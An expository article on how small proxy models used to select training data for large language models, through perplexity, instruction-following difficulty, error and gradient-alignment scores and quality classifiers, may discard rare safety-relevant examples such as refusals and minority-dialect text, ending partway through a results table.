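# Small proxy models in data selection and the loss of rare safety-relevant examples

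## How small models choose training data for large ones

Developers train a large language model to write by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) well. They start with far more text than they use, and choosing which part of this pool to keep is called data selection. The pool is too large for people to read, and running a large model over all of it is very expensive, so developers leave much of the sorting to small models. The large model that will train on the selected data is the target model. A proxy model is a smaller, cheaper model whose behaviour or scores stand in for those of the target.

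The practice saves a great deal of money and works on ordinary benchmarks, but it may lose rare examples, the kinds that make up a very small share of the pool. Some of these affect how safely a model behaves. They include refusals (responses that decline a request, usually because it is harmful), edge cases (requests near the line between what a model should answer and what it should decline), texts in minority dialects, and texts that record minority values (judgements or preferences held by a minority of the people whose views the data record). If small models systematically drop such examples, the target model could keep its average score and still behave worse in situations where safety depends on them.

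### Where training discards data

Pretraining is the stage of training in which a model learns to predict the next token of web pages, books, papers and code. It supplies most of what the model knows and uses most of the computing power, and developers discard more text here than at any other stage. The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of roughly 250 billion web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers run this archive through a series of filters meant to leave only "high-quality" text.

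In the next stage, instruction fine-tuning, the model imitates written answers to at most a few million prompts, including the first examples meant to teach it to refuse. Developers discard answers that are wrong, cut short, repetitive or off-topic. Preference training then shows the model pairs of answers and shifts it towards the better answer in each pair. Developers drop pairs whose answers differ too little or whose better answer is merely longer. Many developers add a last stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic checker or another model grades the attempts. Developers also remove prompts that are too easy or too hard at this stage, because the model learns little from them.

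A forum post in a minority dialect is most likely to be lost when data is selected for pretraining, and a borderline medical question when it is selected for fine-tuning. Selection works similarly at both stages. Albalak and colleagues split every selection method into a function that gives each piece of data a number and a mechanism that uses the numbers to build a dataset. The number is the selection score, and the mechanism is the selection rule, such as keeping the top tenth or sampling equally from clusters.

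### Three jobs for a small model

People use the word "proxy" for three practices that have little in common except low cost.

In a recipe trial, developers train small models on different datasets, then use the recipe behind the best-performing model to train the target model. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as routine among data teams at frontier AI companies. The proxy is a smaller version of the target, and developers assume that datasets will rank in the same order at both sizes. They score whole datasets rather than individual documents, so a rare kind of text disappears only because a recipe without it did as well or better.

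In example scoring, a small model scores each training example, and developers use that score in place of the one the target model would have produced. The modern form of the idea comes from Coleman, Yeh and colleagues (2019). *Selection via Proxy* adapted older selection methods that needed a fully trained large network, replacing it with a smaller network or one with less training. One of the scores counts forgetting events, the times during training that a network gets an example wrong after having got it right. On CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, a small network took 7 minutes to train, compared with 4 hours for the 164-layer target. The target lost no accuracy when trained on only the half of the images with the most forgetting events, and total training time, including the proxy's, fell by a factor of about 1.6. On Amazon product reviews, selection ran up to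 41.9 times faster with fastText, a very light text classifier that averages word vectors, as the proxy.

Small networks worked as proxies because they ranked examples in much the same order as the large ones, even though they made more mistakes. Coleman and colleagues measured this with rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 for how similarly two scorers order the same items, and found it high. But they judged success by average error on a held-out test set, using tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones in a collection with equal numbers of each. Their results therefore don't show what happens to a kind of example that appears once in ten thousand.

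The last job is running a quality filter, a classifier or rule that keeps text resembling a chosen standard of good text. *TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which developers have a large model rate some documents, for instance on whether the content is educational, and then train a small model to predict those ratings for the remaining billions. The small model is a proxy for the rater, or for whatever reference texts the developers picked, and need not imitate the target model. Making it bigger would help it match the rater's judgments but would not make it more like the target.

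Real pipelines combine these jobs. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) cleans its text with a fastText filter and perplexity filtering, which scores a document by how poorly a language model predicts it. It then compares data mixtures using proxies made by merging the weights of already trained models, which avoids a new training run for each mixture.

### One pipeline from web crawl to finished model

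The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish enough for readers to trace whether a document was kept in the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step in building a family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

They began with 252.6 billion web documents and cut these to 38.8 billion, mostly with simple rules about length, symbols, repetition and spam. The one small model used in this step was a fastText language classifier, which removed 6.2 billion documents it classified as non-English. Deleting duplicates left 9.7 billion.

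Two more fastText classifiers then sorted the remaining documents. One assigned each document to one of 24 topics, and the other gave it a quality score. The quality classifier's positive training examples came from two collections of instructions and dialogues written largely by AI, a set of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and logs of real conversations with a chatbot. Its negative examples were a sample of ordinary web text, so a page scores well if it looks more like a helpful answer than like the average web page.

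The team ranked documents within each topic, discarded the bottom 40%, and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The number of copies rises from zero at the 40th percentile, so documents just above the cutoff were also unlikely to be included. The training set included 3.15 billion distinct web documents, about a third of the deduplicated pool and 1.2% of the crawl. Ranking within topics gives some protection, because the better pages in a low-scoring topic can still be selected, which a single cut across the whole pool does not guarantee. The web data for the previous generation, OLMo 2, came from a single cut, which kept the top 10% as scored by a fastText classifier, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Neither method gives this protection to a rare kind of text within a large topic.

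The team used recipe trials to decide how much of each topic to include. They trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with a different random mixture of topics. *Olmix* (2026), which describes the method, used 128 such runs for the web topics. For each benchmark task, the team fitted a formula that predicted performance from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. That mixture leaned heavily towards science, mathematics and software. When the team tested it on models with 1 billion parameters, average performance improved, but 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse. The tasks at this stage cover only mathematics, code and question answering, and safety benchmarks are not used until later stages. The trials therefore gave no obvious reason to include a page whose only use was to teach a model something about refusing or about a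 minority dialect.

The evidence from the fine-tuning data is more mixed. The filters removed reasoning traces reflecting Chinese political values and some conversations tagged as unsafe, so values were sometimes an explicit reason for removal. But the team also deliberately added three safety datasets, which make up 89,642 of the 2.27 million prompts (about 4%) for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Examples added by category do not have to compete on a general quality score, which counts against the worry that data selection will lose rare safety-relevant examples.

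Example scoring is also used in reinforcement learning. For one set of chat prompts, Ettinger and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family write eight answers to each prompt, then dropped prompts where the answers overlapped with a reference answer too much or too little. They say the lower cutoff removes "both noisy and overly difficult samples", so it does not separate the two. They also had the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model attempt each prompt eight times and removed those it solved six times or more. For lack of time and computing power, they started from the same filtered set for the 32-billion-parameter model, so the smaller Olmo model chose training data for the larger one.

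Data selection decisions made for one model can also affect later ones. *OPEN-1B* (2026) relied on the quality filters of existing public datasets instead of refiltering. From one of them, FineWeb-Edu, it kept only the roughly one quarter of documents that a classifier had scored at least 3 for educational value.

### What the small models save

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A 30-million-parameter model trained on 3 billion tokens therefore takes about 5.4 × 10^17 operations. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives 2.6 × 10^23 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, about 480,000 times as many. All 128 trial runs together use less than a three-thousandth of the compute of one full-size run. Testing all 128 mixtures at full size would be prohibitively expensive.

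Scoring has the same problem. Running a model over text, without training it, takes about two operations per parameter per token. Passing the pool of 8 trillion web tokens once through the 32-billion-parameter Olmo would take around 5 × 10^23 operations, nearly half of what pretraining that model took. By contrast, Ettinger and colleagues report about $11,300 for the whole rule-based stage of web processing, including a pass with quality classifiers, and estimate $2.75 million for training the 32-billion-parameter model. Given these figures, developers are not going to give up small models, but they can choose which small model to use, what it measures, and where to set the cutoff.

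### The argument in five premises

Set out as an argument, the suspicion runs like this:

1. Scores built around average performance give rare examples low value.
2. Selection by such scores removes rare kinds of data and not only noise.
3. A small scorer does this more than a large one.
4. Refusals, edge cases and minority values are among what selection removes.
5. The loss shows in the finished model, and later training does not repair it.

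The full conclusion needs all five premises, and none is obvious. Selecting examples by counting forgetting events, for instance, favours those that are hard for a network to learn, so a rare example might easily be kept. If a large scorer drops just as much as a small one, the problem may still be serious, but it is not specific to small models. If a modest amount of later safety training restores the lost behaviour, the loss hardly matters in practice. No known experiment follows one kind of example through all five steps, so the conclusion has to be inferred from separate studies.

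Three possible causes are easy to confuse in those studies: the size of the proxy, the reference set (the examples or benchmark that define what the selected data should improve or resemble), and the selection rule. In the Olmo 3 experiments, changing either the reference set or the rule alone made a difference. With the same quality scores, 1-billion-parameter models did clearly better on code when the team repeated the best documents than when it simply kept the top 10%. Optimizing the mixture for mathematics instead of question answering, using the same small proxies, changed the mixture and improved performance on mathematics.

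The effect of classifier size is harder to isolate. To save money, the team replaced a topic classifier of 140 million parameters with fastText. The fastText version found 90% of the test pages about food but only 57% of those about history and geography. The gap may be due to the classifier's small size, or history pages may be hard for a large classifier to tell from pages on similar topics too. Only a comparison of both classifiers on the same pages would settle the question.

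The remedy depends on why the rare examples are lost. If the scorer is too small, a larger one should help. If the reference set contains no refusals or dialect, a larger scorer may only reproduce that omission more accurately. If the selection rule is the cause, developers could keep the same small model and scores but reserve places for the rare examples.

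## What selection scores measure and how they treat a rare example

Premise 1 is that scores built around average performance give rare examples low value. A selection score is a formula, so we can settle much of this by working out roughly what each score gives a refusal or a page in a minority dialect. The results differ a lot between scores.

Four of the five main kinds of score start from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For one token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

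### Perplexity

Perplexity turns the average loss over a text back into something like a number of choices:

PPL(text) = exp(average over tokens of −log p(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means the model did about as well as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. Developers can rank text by perplexity and keep the low end, the middle or the high end. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried all three in *When Less is More*. They ranked 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl, kept between 10% and 70% of the data from one part of the ranking at a time, and trained new 124-million-parameter models on the selected data. The middle worked best and the low end worst. When a 52-billion-parameter model did the ranking, training on the middle half of the data improved perplexity on held-out web text by 0.97% compared with training on the full dataset.

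A rule that keeps only text with mid-range perplexity removes both tails, and safety-relevant text could be in either. A post in a dialect that was rare in the scoring model's training data has high perplexity because the model assigns low probability to its spellings and constructions. A crisis-line notice that many sites repeat word for word has very low perplexity, even though such notices are a tiny share of the web. Some earlier pipelines removed only high-perplexity text, using Wikipedia as the standard of natural language, so they would keep the notice but remove the dialect post.

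These placements are inferences, since Marion and colleagues did not track particular kinds of text. Their main measure also could hardly have detected the removal of a rare kind of text. If a kind of text makes up one ten-thousandth of the test tokens and the model's loss on it rises by 50%, the average loss rises by about 0.005%. They had also removed documents with explicit words or toxic content before computing any scores, so some safety-relevant text was never ranked.

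The choice of scoring model affected the results. The 52-billion-parameter scorer led to models with 2.2% better average perplexity than a 124-million-parameter scorer did. At the smaller size, using a scorer trained on Wikipedia instead of Common Crawl improved average perplexity by 0.69%. But a scorer trained only on Wikipedia would probably rate dialect as even less probable, so the average could improve while the outcome for rare text gets worse.

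### Instruction-following difficulty

Fine-tuning data comes in pairs of an instruction and a response, and perplexity suits it badly. A response may be improbable because it contains unusual names, which has nothing to do with how well it answers the instruction. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) corrects for this by scoring the response twice, with the instruction in front of it and without:

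IFD = PPL(response | instruction) / PPL(response)

In *From Quantity to Quality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the IFD score as a ratio of losses rather than perplexities. The two versions can order pairs slightly differently but agree on which pairs score exactly 1. A low IFD means that the instruction makes the response much easier to predict, which they take as a sign that the model has little left to learn from the pair. A high IFD means that the instruction helps only slightly, so the pair is hard and worth training on. At 1 or above, the instruction doesn't help, and they discard the pair as a mismatch.

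Developers therefore discard pairs that score 1 or more and keep the highest-scoring of the rest, so the most valued pairs fall just below the cutoff. On Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written pairs, requests to write a story, generate a list or explain a concept dominated the top 5%. Requests to rewrite, edit or classify a sentence filled the bottom 5%, presumably because such instructions already contain much of the answer.

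### GPT-2 as a filter for larger models

Computing IFD with the target model is slow. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, tested GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, as a faster substitute. The paper compared GPT-2's scores with those of LLaMA2-7B, which is about 56 times larger, on three datasets: Alpaca, a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4, and WizardLM, which has more complex instructions.

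| Dataset | Rank correlation of IFD scores | Shared examples, top 5% | Shared examples, top 10% | Shared examples, top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.68 | 28% | 41% | 49% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 0.79 | 24% | 40% | 51% |
| WizardLM 70k | 0.80 | 42% | 54% | 61% |

The correlations are high, and the authors conclude that weak and strong models agree on which instructions are difficult. But selection uses only the top of the ranking, where agreement is much weaker. When GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B each selected their top 5%, they shared 24% to 42% of their examples. That is far more than the 5% or so expected by chance, but LLaMA2-7B would not have selected most of GPT-2's picks. Size alone does not explain the gap. On Alpaca-GPT4, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 shared only 18% of its top 5% with LLaMA2-7B, less than the smallest version did, while GPT-Neo, a different model of similar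 size, shared 33%.

The group then fine-tuned LLaMA2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the 5%, 10% or 15% of pairs that GPT-2 ranked highest. GPT-4 compared their answers to 218 test instructions with those of models trained on all the data. The winning score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a score above 1 means the model won more often than it lost. For the 7-billion-parameter model on Alpaca, GPT-2's top 5% scored 1.13, a random 5% scored 0.94, and 5% picked by GPT-2's perplexity scored 0.26. When LLaMA2-7B did the filtering, the score was 1.30, so filtering with GPT-2 produced less than half as much gain over the full dataset. Filtering took 8 minutes with GPT-2 and 161 minutes with LLaMA2-7B.

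Human judges mostly agreed, preferring the model trained on 5% of Alpaca on 50 of 100 instructions and the full-data model on 32, with 18 ties. The result on the GPT-4 version was nearly even, at 49 to 46. None of these tests measured refusals, and Li and colleagues mention that AlpacaEval, one of their benchmarks, leaves out safety. The experiment is good evidence that a very small model can choose data that raises average quality, but it doesn't show what happened to any refusals in the pool.

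### Two refusals under the same score

Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, rewrite IFD in a form that makes it possible to estimate what a refusal would get:

IFD = exp(−average over response tokens of Δ)

Here Δ is how much the instruction raises the log-probability of a token. If Δ is only 0.01 for every token, the response hardly depends on the instruction, but its IFD is 0.99 and it ranks near the top. Fu and colleagues consider this a flaw in the score.

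There seem to be no published IFD scores for refusals, so the rest of this comparison is inference and uses invented numbers. A stock refusal of ten tokens, such as a bare apology and a statement that the assistant can't help, would fit thousands of requests, so Δ is close to zero throughout. If Δ is 0 for the first token and 0.01 for each of the other nine, the IFD is 0.991 and the refusal is among the first examples selected. If the request instead makes the opening apology slightly less likely, with a Δ of −0.2 for the first token, the IFD is 1.011 and the filter discards the refusal as a mismatched pair.

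The second outcome seems more likely with GPT-2. It was trained on web pages that predate modern chatbots, where a polite apology seldom followed a request for something harmful. A newer model trained on many chatbot transcripts might easily predict the apology given the request, which would produce a much lower IFD. The choice of proxy therefore matters here, though more because of its training data than its size.

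A detailed refusal scores differently. Suppose it runs to 100 tokens and explains the danger, the law and what the person could do instead. The request makes twenty of those tokens much more likely, with a Δ of 1.5 each, and the other eighty have a Δ of 0.01 each. The IFD is then about 0.73. This refusal would not be mistaken for a mismatch, but it is ranked against story-writing prompts for a place in the top 5%.

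Whether the detailed refusal is kept then depends on the selection rule. *Superfiltering* keeps only the examples with the highest scores below 1 and might well drop it. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training examples in the hardware-description language Verilog, discards only pairs with an IFD score of 1 or above, a rule that would keep the refusal.

The worst case is a filter that keeps stock refusals, which score 0.99, and drops detailed ones, which score 0.73. The target model would still train on refusals, but few would explain the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests, which the model needs to learn to handle edge cases. Detailed refusals can be the majority before filtering. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined 256 examples from one safety-tuning dataset and found that most responses containing a refusal phrase also gave a reason.

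Chance differences in wording can also change an example's score. When Fu and colleagues replaced "average" with "mean" in an instruction asking for the average of four integers, the IFD fell sharply. A response with a score close to 1 may therefore be selected or removed because of how the instruction happens to be worded.

### Error and gradient size early in training

The next two scores measure how much a model still gets wrong. They come from Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, who developed them for image classifiers. The gradient of an example is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how the loss on that example would change if each parameter moved slightly. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The GraNd score is the length of this list treated as an arrow, and the EL2N score is a cheaper stand-in that looks only at the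 model's output:

GraNd = expected length of the gradient

EL2N = expected length of (predicted probabilities − correct answer)

"Expected" means averaged over several training runs, each from a different random starting point. Paul and colleagues used ten runs and found EL2N was already useful after a few passes through the data.

The argument for keeping high-scoring examples rests on a short proof. Removing one example from a training step changes how fast the loss falls on any other example by at most a constant times the length of the removed example's gradient. An example with a tiny gradient therefore can't matter much at that step, so dropping it is safe. But an example with a large gradient doesn't necessarily matter, because large gradients from different examples can cancel each other out.

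Error-based scores such as EL2N tend to be high for rare examples. For instance, a classifier that sorts requests into "answer" and "decline" might give "decline" a probability of only 0.1 for an unusual request that it should decline. The error vector is then (0.9, −0.9), and its length, the EL2N score, is about 1.27, close to the maximum of 1.41. A routine request that the classifier gets right with probability 0.95 scores 0.07. Early in training, a model has seen few examples of a rare kind, so its errors on them tend to be large, and a rule that keeps examples with large errors also keeps the rare ones.

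Keeping the highest-scoring examples has two problems. First, mislabelled examples also produce large errors, and in the image experiments, dropping a few of the highest-scoring examples improved accuracy. A developer who does this to remove noise may also remove rare examples. Second, the rule did not work as well on pretraining text. Marion and colleagues averaged EL2N over the tokens of each web document and got their best results by keeping documents from the middle of the ranking, but even those results did not beat training on the full dataset. The exception to premise 1 therefore holds, but it applies to a rule that had little success on pretraining text, where developers discard the most data.

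### Gradient alignment with a reference set

GraNd scores an example by the length of its gradient and ignores the direction, so an example can score high even if training on it makes the model worse at everything the developer cares about. Gradient alignment scores, also called influence scores, take direction into account by comparing each training example's gradient with those of a reference set.

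Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, set out the derivation. Let z be a training example, r an item in the reference set, and η the size of a training step. For a small step, the loss on r changes by approximately its gradient multiplied by the movement of the parameters:

change in loss(r) ≈ gradient(r) · (change in parameters)

A basic training step on z moves the parameters by −η × gradient(z). Substituting this gives:

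change in loss(r) ≈ −η × gradient(r) · gradient(z)

The dot product of the two gradients is positive when they point in similar directions, and then a training step on z also lowers the loss on r. When it is negative, a step on z raises the loss on r. Adding the dot products from several points in training gives the influence of z on r. Developers keep the examples with the highest influence. Xia and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples this way, using as few as nine reference items.

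The gradient of a response is an average over its tokens, and this average has a larger magnitude for short responses, so the plain dot product strongly favours short examples. LESS corrects for this by dividing the dot product by the magnitudes of both gradients, which leaves only the angle between them. Without this correction, a ten-token refusal would get an exaggerated score, whether positive or negative.

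Datamodels reach a similar kind of number by another route. A datamodel is a simple function that predicts the loss on one reference item from the list of examples in the training set. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DSDM*, use a linear version, in which each training example has a fixed weight for each reference item. They average these weights over the reference set and keep the examples with the lowest averages, since a low weight means a lower predicted loss. Apart from the reversed sign, the selection works as it does for alignment:

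score(z) = average over reference items r of the effect of z on r

### A refusal against 1,000 reference items

This average is where a rare example gets into trouble. Suppose the reference set has 1,000 items and 2 of them are safety prompts. Training on a certain refusal makes the model slightly more inclined to decline ordinary requests, so its alignment with the 998 ordinary items is −0.01. With the two safety prompts it is +1, the maximum possible. The numbers are invented to show the mechanism. The refusal's score is:

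0.998 × (−0.01) + 0.002 × 1 = −0.008

An example with no bearing on any reference item scores 0. The refusal ranks below such an example, even though it is as useful for safety as an example can be.

If safety prompts make up a share p of the reference set, the refusal scores 1.01p − 0.01, which is positive once p exceeds about 1%, or ten prompts in this set. A positive score may not be enough, because developers keep only the top of the ranking. An ordinary coding example with an alignment of 0.05 with the ordinary items and 0 with the safety prompts outranks the refusal unless there are at least 57 safety prompts. Even if the refusal did no harm elsewhere, with an alignment of exactly 0 with ordinary items, it would score 0.002 in the original set, against almost 0.05 for the coding example.

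The proxy's size does not cause this problem, because the refusal would not be selected even if the alignments were computed perfectly from the target model. A small proxy would add a separate problem only if it got the alignments wrong.

*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) describes how opposing contributions cancel when influence scores are averaged, and how a few large ones can outweigh the rest. It tests ranking and voting methods as replacements for averaging. These methods leave out reference items that the model currently gets wrong, which would be a drawback in selecting safety data because the model most needs data for the safety prompts it fails.

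Changing the reference set can reverse the outcome. *Two to Tango* (2026), which aims to keep a model safe while it is fine-tuned for a new task, uses a reference pool of safety prompts with safe responses. It keeps a training example only if the example's gradient is compatible with a direction computed from that pool. The refusal from the worked example would score 1 there, and ordinary examples that conflict with it would be at risk of removal.

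### Replacing the average

Developers can also keep the reference set and combine the scores differently. LESS divides the reference set into subtasks, averages within each, and gives each training example its highest score on any subtask. If the two safety prompts formed their own subtask, the refusal would score 1 and rank at the top. If they were part of a general "chat" subtask, the other prompts would outweigh them, as before. Xia and colleagues tested LESS on academic knowledge, multilingual question answering and reasoning, so its effect on refusals is inferred from the scoring rule.

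Taking the best score has its own weakness, because influence is not on the same scale for every task. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the LESS rule to seven benchmarks with the same number of reference items for each. The selection tilted heavily towards MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because influence on MMLU was larger. Even on MMLU, the selected data often did worse than a random sample. With 10% of the data, random selection averaged 44.9 across the benchmarks and LESS averaged 44.4.

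Dai and colleagues' remedy rescales the scores for each reference item to a common mean and spread, then picks examples one at a time, choosing whichever adds most where the data chosen so far is weakest. This method averaged 46.0. In the worked example, it would probably pick the refusal early, because nothing else raises the score on the safety prompts, and then move on once it had enough refusals. Dai and colleagues did not test safety, but this is the published rule that best fits the problem of a rare, valuable example.

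Some alternatives to the average would not help a rare example. *ICONS* (2025), which selects data for models that handle both images and text, found that influence scores were spread more than six times as widely on one benchmark as on another. It therefore uses a majority vote, in which an example needs to rank highly for many tasks. A refusal that matters for only one task would get one vote. *ICONS* also warns that methods based on ranks within each task can overfit to outlier tasks and reduce performance on mainstream ones, and safety is an outlier task when the goal is average performance.

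### Resemblance to a reference corpus

The last kind of score needs no loss or gradient from a language model. It measures how much more typical a document is of a reference corpus than of the pool:

ratio(x) = frequency of texts like x in the reference corpus / frequency of texts like x in the pool

Engstrom and colleagues describe two common versions, the quality classifier and importance resampling. Importance resampling compares short runs of words and samples documents so that the sample matches the reference corpus. Both methods favour documents with a high ratio.

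Rarity in the pool does not lower this score. If one kind of refusal makes up 1 in 10,000 documents in the pool and 1 in 1,000 in the reference corpus, its ratio is 10. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of pool and reference documents would rate it 91% likely to be a reference text. If it makes up only 1 in 100,000 reference texts, the ratio is 0.1 and the rating falls to 9%. The score therefore depends on how many such texts the people who chose the reference corpus included. The Olmo 3 classifier used instructions and chatbot conversations as its positive examples, so it might give a high score to a page that politely explains a refusal and a low score to a forum post in dialect.

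Real classifiers are cruder than this ratio. A fastText classifier has trouble distinguishing a warning about mixing two cleaning products from instructions for mixing them, because the two use nearly the same words. Resemblance may not reliably predict even average performance. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, selecting data by resemblance often did no better than selecting it at random.

### Where premise 1 holds

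Premise 1 holds for gradient alignment and datamodels when developers average them over a reference set that contains very few items of the rare kind, because the low value then follows directly from the formula. It also holds for resemblance scores if the reference corpus has a smaller proportion of such texts than the pool. For perplexity, the premise holds for dialect whenever developers remove high-perplexity texts, but a standard warning or notice is at risk only when they also remove low-perplexity texts.

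The premise that selection scores discard rare safety examples is wrong for EL2N and GraNd if developers keep the top-ranked examples and do not trim them as noise. It is also wrong for alignment scores that developers compute separately for a safety subtask and put on a common scale. For IFD, whether a stock refusal would land in the best group or the discarded one cannot be predicted in general from the formula, so someone would have to score real refusals to find out.

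## Telling rare examples from hard, noisy and redundant ones

Most of what a filter discards can be lost without harm, because web pages repeat each other and people mislabel examples. Premise 2 is that selection also removes rare kinds of data that a model could have learned from. Testing this premise requires distinguishing whether an example is rare, hard to learn, mislabelled or redundant, because these properties can produce similar scores.

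A rare example can be easy to learn. Suppose 20 of a million fine-tuning pairs are everyday medical questions in Shetland dialect. The answers are standard, and a model might well learn to handle the dialect from those 20.

An example is hard to learn if a model keeps getting it wrong even after training on many like it. For example, questions about drug overdoses are common but can be hard, because the right response can depend on a few words suggesting that the person asking is a nurse or is in distress.

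An example is mislabelled if its recorded answer is wrong, as when a question about how to kill a frozen computer process is paired with a refusal. *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification* describes poor labelling as an especially serious problem in datasets for detecting harmful language, and uses EL2N to prune a dataset about sexism.

An example is redundant if the model can learn the same thing from the rest of the data. A refusal can be both rare and redundant. Suppose the same million pairs contain 200 refusals, to requests ranging from forged prescriptions to pipe bombs, and all 200 use the same two sentences. A deduplication step that compares responses keeps one and discards 199, so the share of refusals falls from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in a million. Although only the wording was redundant, the step also removes 199 different examples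 of requests the model should decline.

Developers should correct or remove mislabelled examples and thin out redundant ones, but they usually want to keep rare and hard ones. Error-based scores such as EL2N tend to be high for both rare and mislabelled examples, so developers cannot use these scores alone to decide which examples to keep.

D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) measured this overlap in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 so that 20% of the images were atypical, 20% had randomly shuffled labels and 60% were typical. They ranked the images by the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. Atypical and mislabelled images both got low probabilities, and by the end of training the ranking did not separate them.

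The unusual and mislabelled images did separate when the model also trained on randomly flipped and cropped copies. The copies helped it learn an unusual picture of a horse, but not a horse labelled as a donkey. There is no equally safe way to vary text, because changing a few words in a borderline request can change whether the model should answer it.

### Why a single example can matter

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that the difficulty has a cause beyond the choice of score. His model treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a "long tail". A dataset of n examples therefore contains many subpopulations with only one example each.

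Some of these single examples come from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n. Another n examples would contain about one more of the same kind, so learning it is worthwhile. Others are outliers from subpopulations so rare that they may never appear again. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart from one example, so the most accurate learner has to memorise both, including some that turn out to be useless.

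Feldman's theorem puts a price on failing to do so:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation and E is an average over subpopulations. A subpopulation appears exactly once in n draws with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once.

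Feldman gives an example with 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and τ is about 0.47/n. For a problem with ten equally common classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that fits none of these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

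Filtering followed by training counts as one learner in this theoretical model, so the bound also covers single examples that a filter discards, as long as their labels can't be inferred from the remaining data. That condition may fail for refusals, because a model that has learned to decline many harmful requests may decline a new kind without training on an example of it.

The bound also weights mistakes only by how often they occur. In the Zipf example, getting one example wrong adds only about 0.001 percentage points to the average error, even if the mistake is dangerous.

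### Removing the influential examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for such examples in real image datasets. They defined the influence of a training example on a test example as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(test example correct, training example included) − P(test example correct, training example left out)

An example's influence on itself is how much more often networks label it correctly when they have trained on it, which measures how far they have memorised it. Measuring this by leaving out each example in turn would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100. For each image, they compared accuracy on that image between the networks that had trained on it and those that had not.

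Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised a model's chance of classifying a test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 888 test images, nearly 9% of the test set, and 774 of these had only one such training image. When they removed the influential training images, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of that drop came from the affected images.

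Some of the pairs are artefacts of data collection. An influence above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which are common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar-looking photographs that were not taken together. The effect was also smaller on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, where it affected 2.9% of test images.

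Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster method. They trained one network on the full dataset and then retrained only its last layer on each subset, which cut training time by a factor of 720. This method found 38 memorised images, compared with 18,099 for the full method, even though its models were more accurate on the test set (75.8% against 72.3%). A faster substitute can therefore do well on average and still miss nearly every example that depends on memorisation. Here, this happened because the fixed layers had already learned from every image, including those supposedly left out, not because of model size.

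### Losing whole classes while the average holds up

*DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) tested how data pruning, the removal of training examples by score, affects individual classes in the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. It recorded average accuracy and accuracy on the worst class for each dataset.

The study compared random pruning with five methods: EL2N, GraNd, the count of forgetting events, CoreSet and Dynamic Uncertainty. CoreSet picks images that together cover the range of the network's internal representations. Dynamic Uncertainty keeps the images for which the probability of the correct class fluctuates most during training.

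Dynamic Uncertainty had arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but did very badly on the worst classes. When it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, it removed some classes entirely. It pruned most heavily in classes that were already difficult for the network, probably because the predicted probability of the correct class stays near zero for an image the network never learns, so that image scores as low as one the network always gets right.

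The other methods did less damage, but their effect depended strongly on how much data they kept. Training on all of CIFAR-100 gave an average accuracy of 70.0% and a worst-class accuracy of 35.8%. With pruning, Vysogorets and colleagues got these results:

| Method on CIFAR-100 (average / worst class, %) | 80% kept | 50% kept | 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.2 / 33.0 | 64.8 / 30.1 | 59.1 / 24.7 |
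| GraNd | 69.3 / 39.0 | 58.5 / 31.7 | 40.4 / 12.3 |
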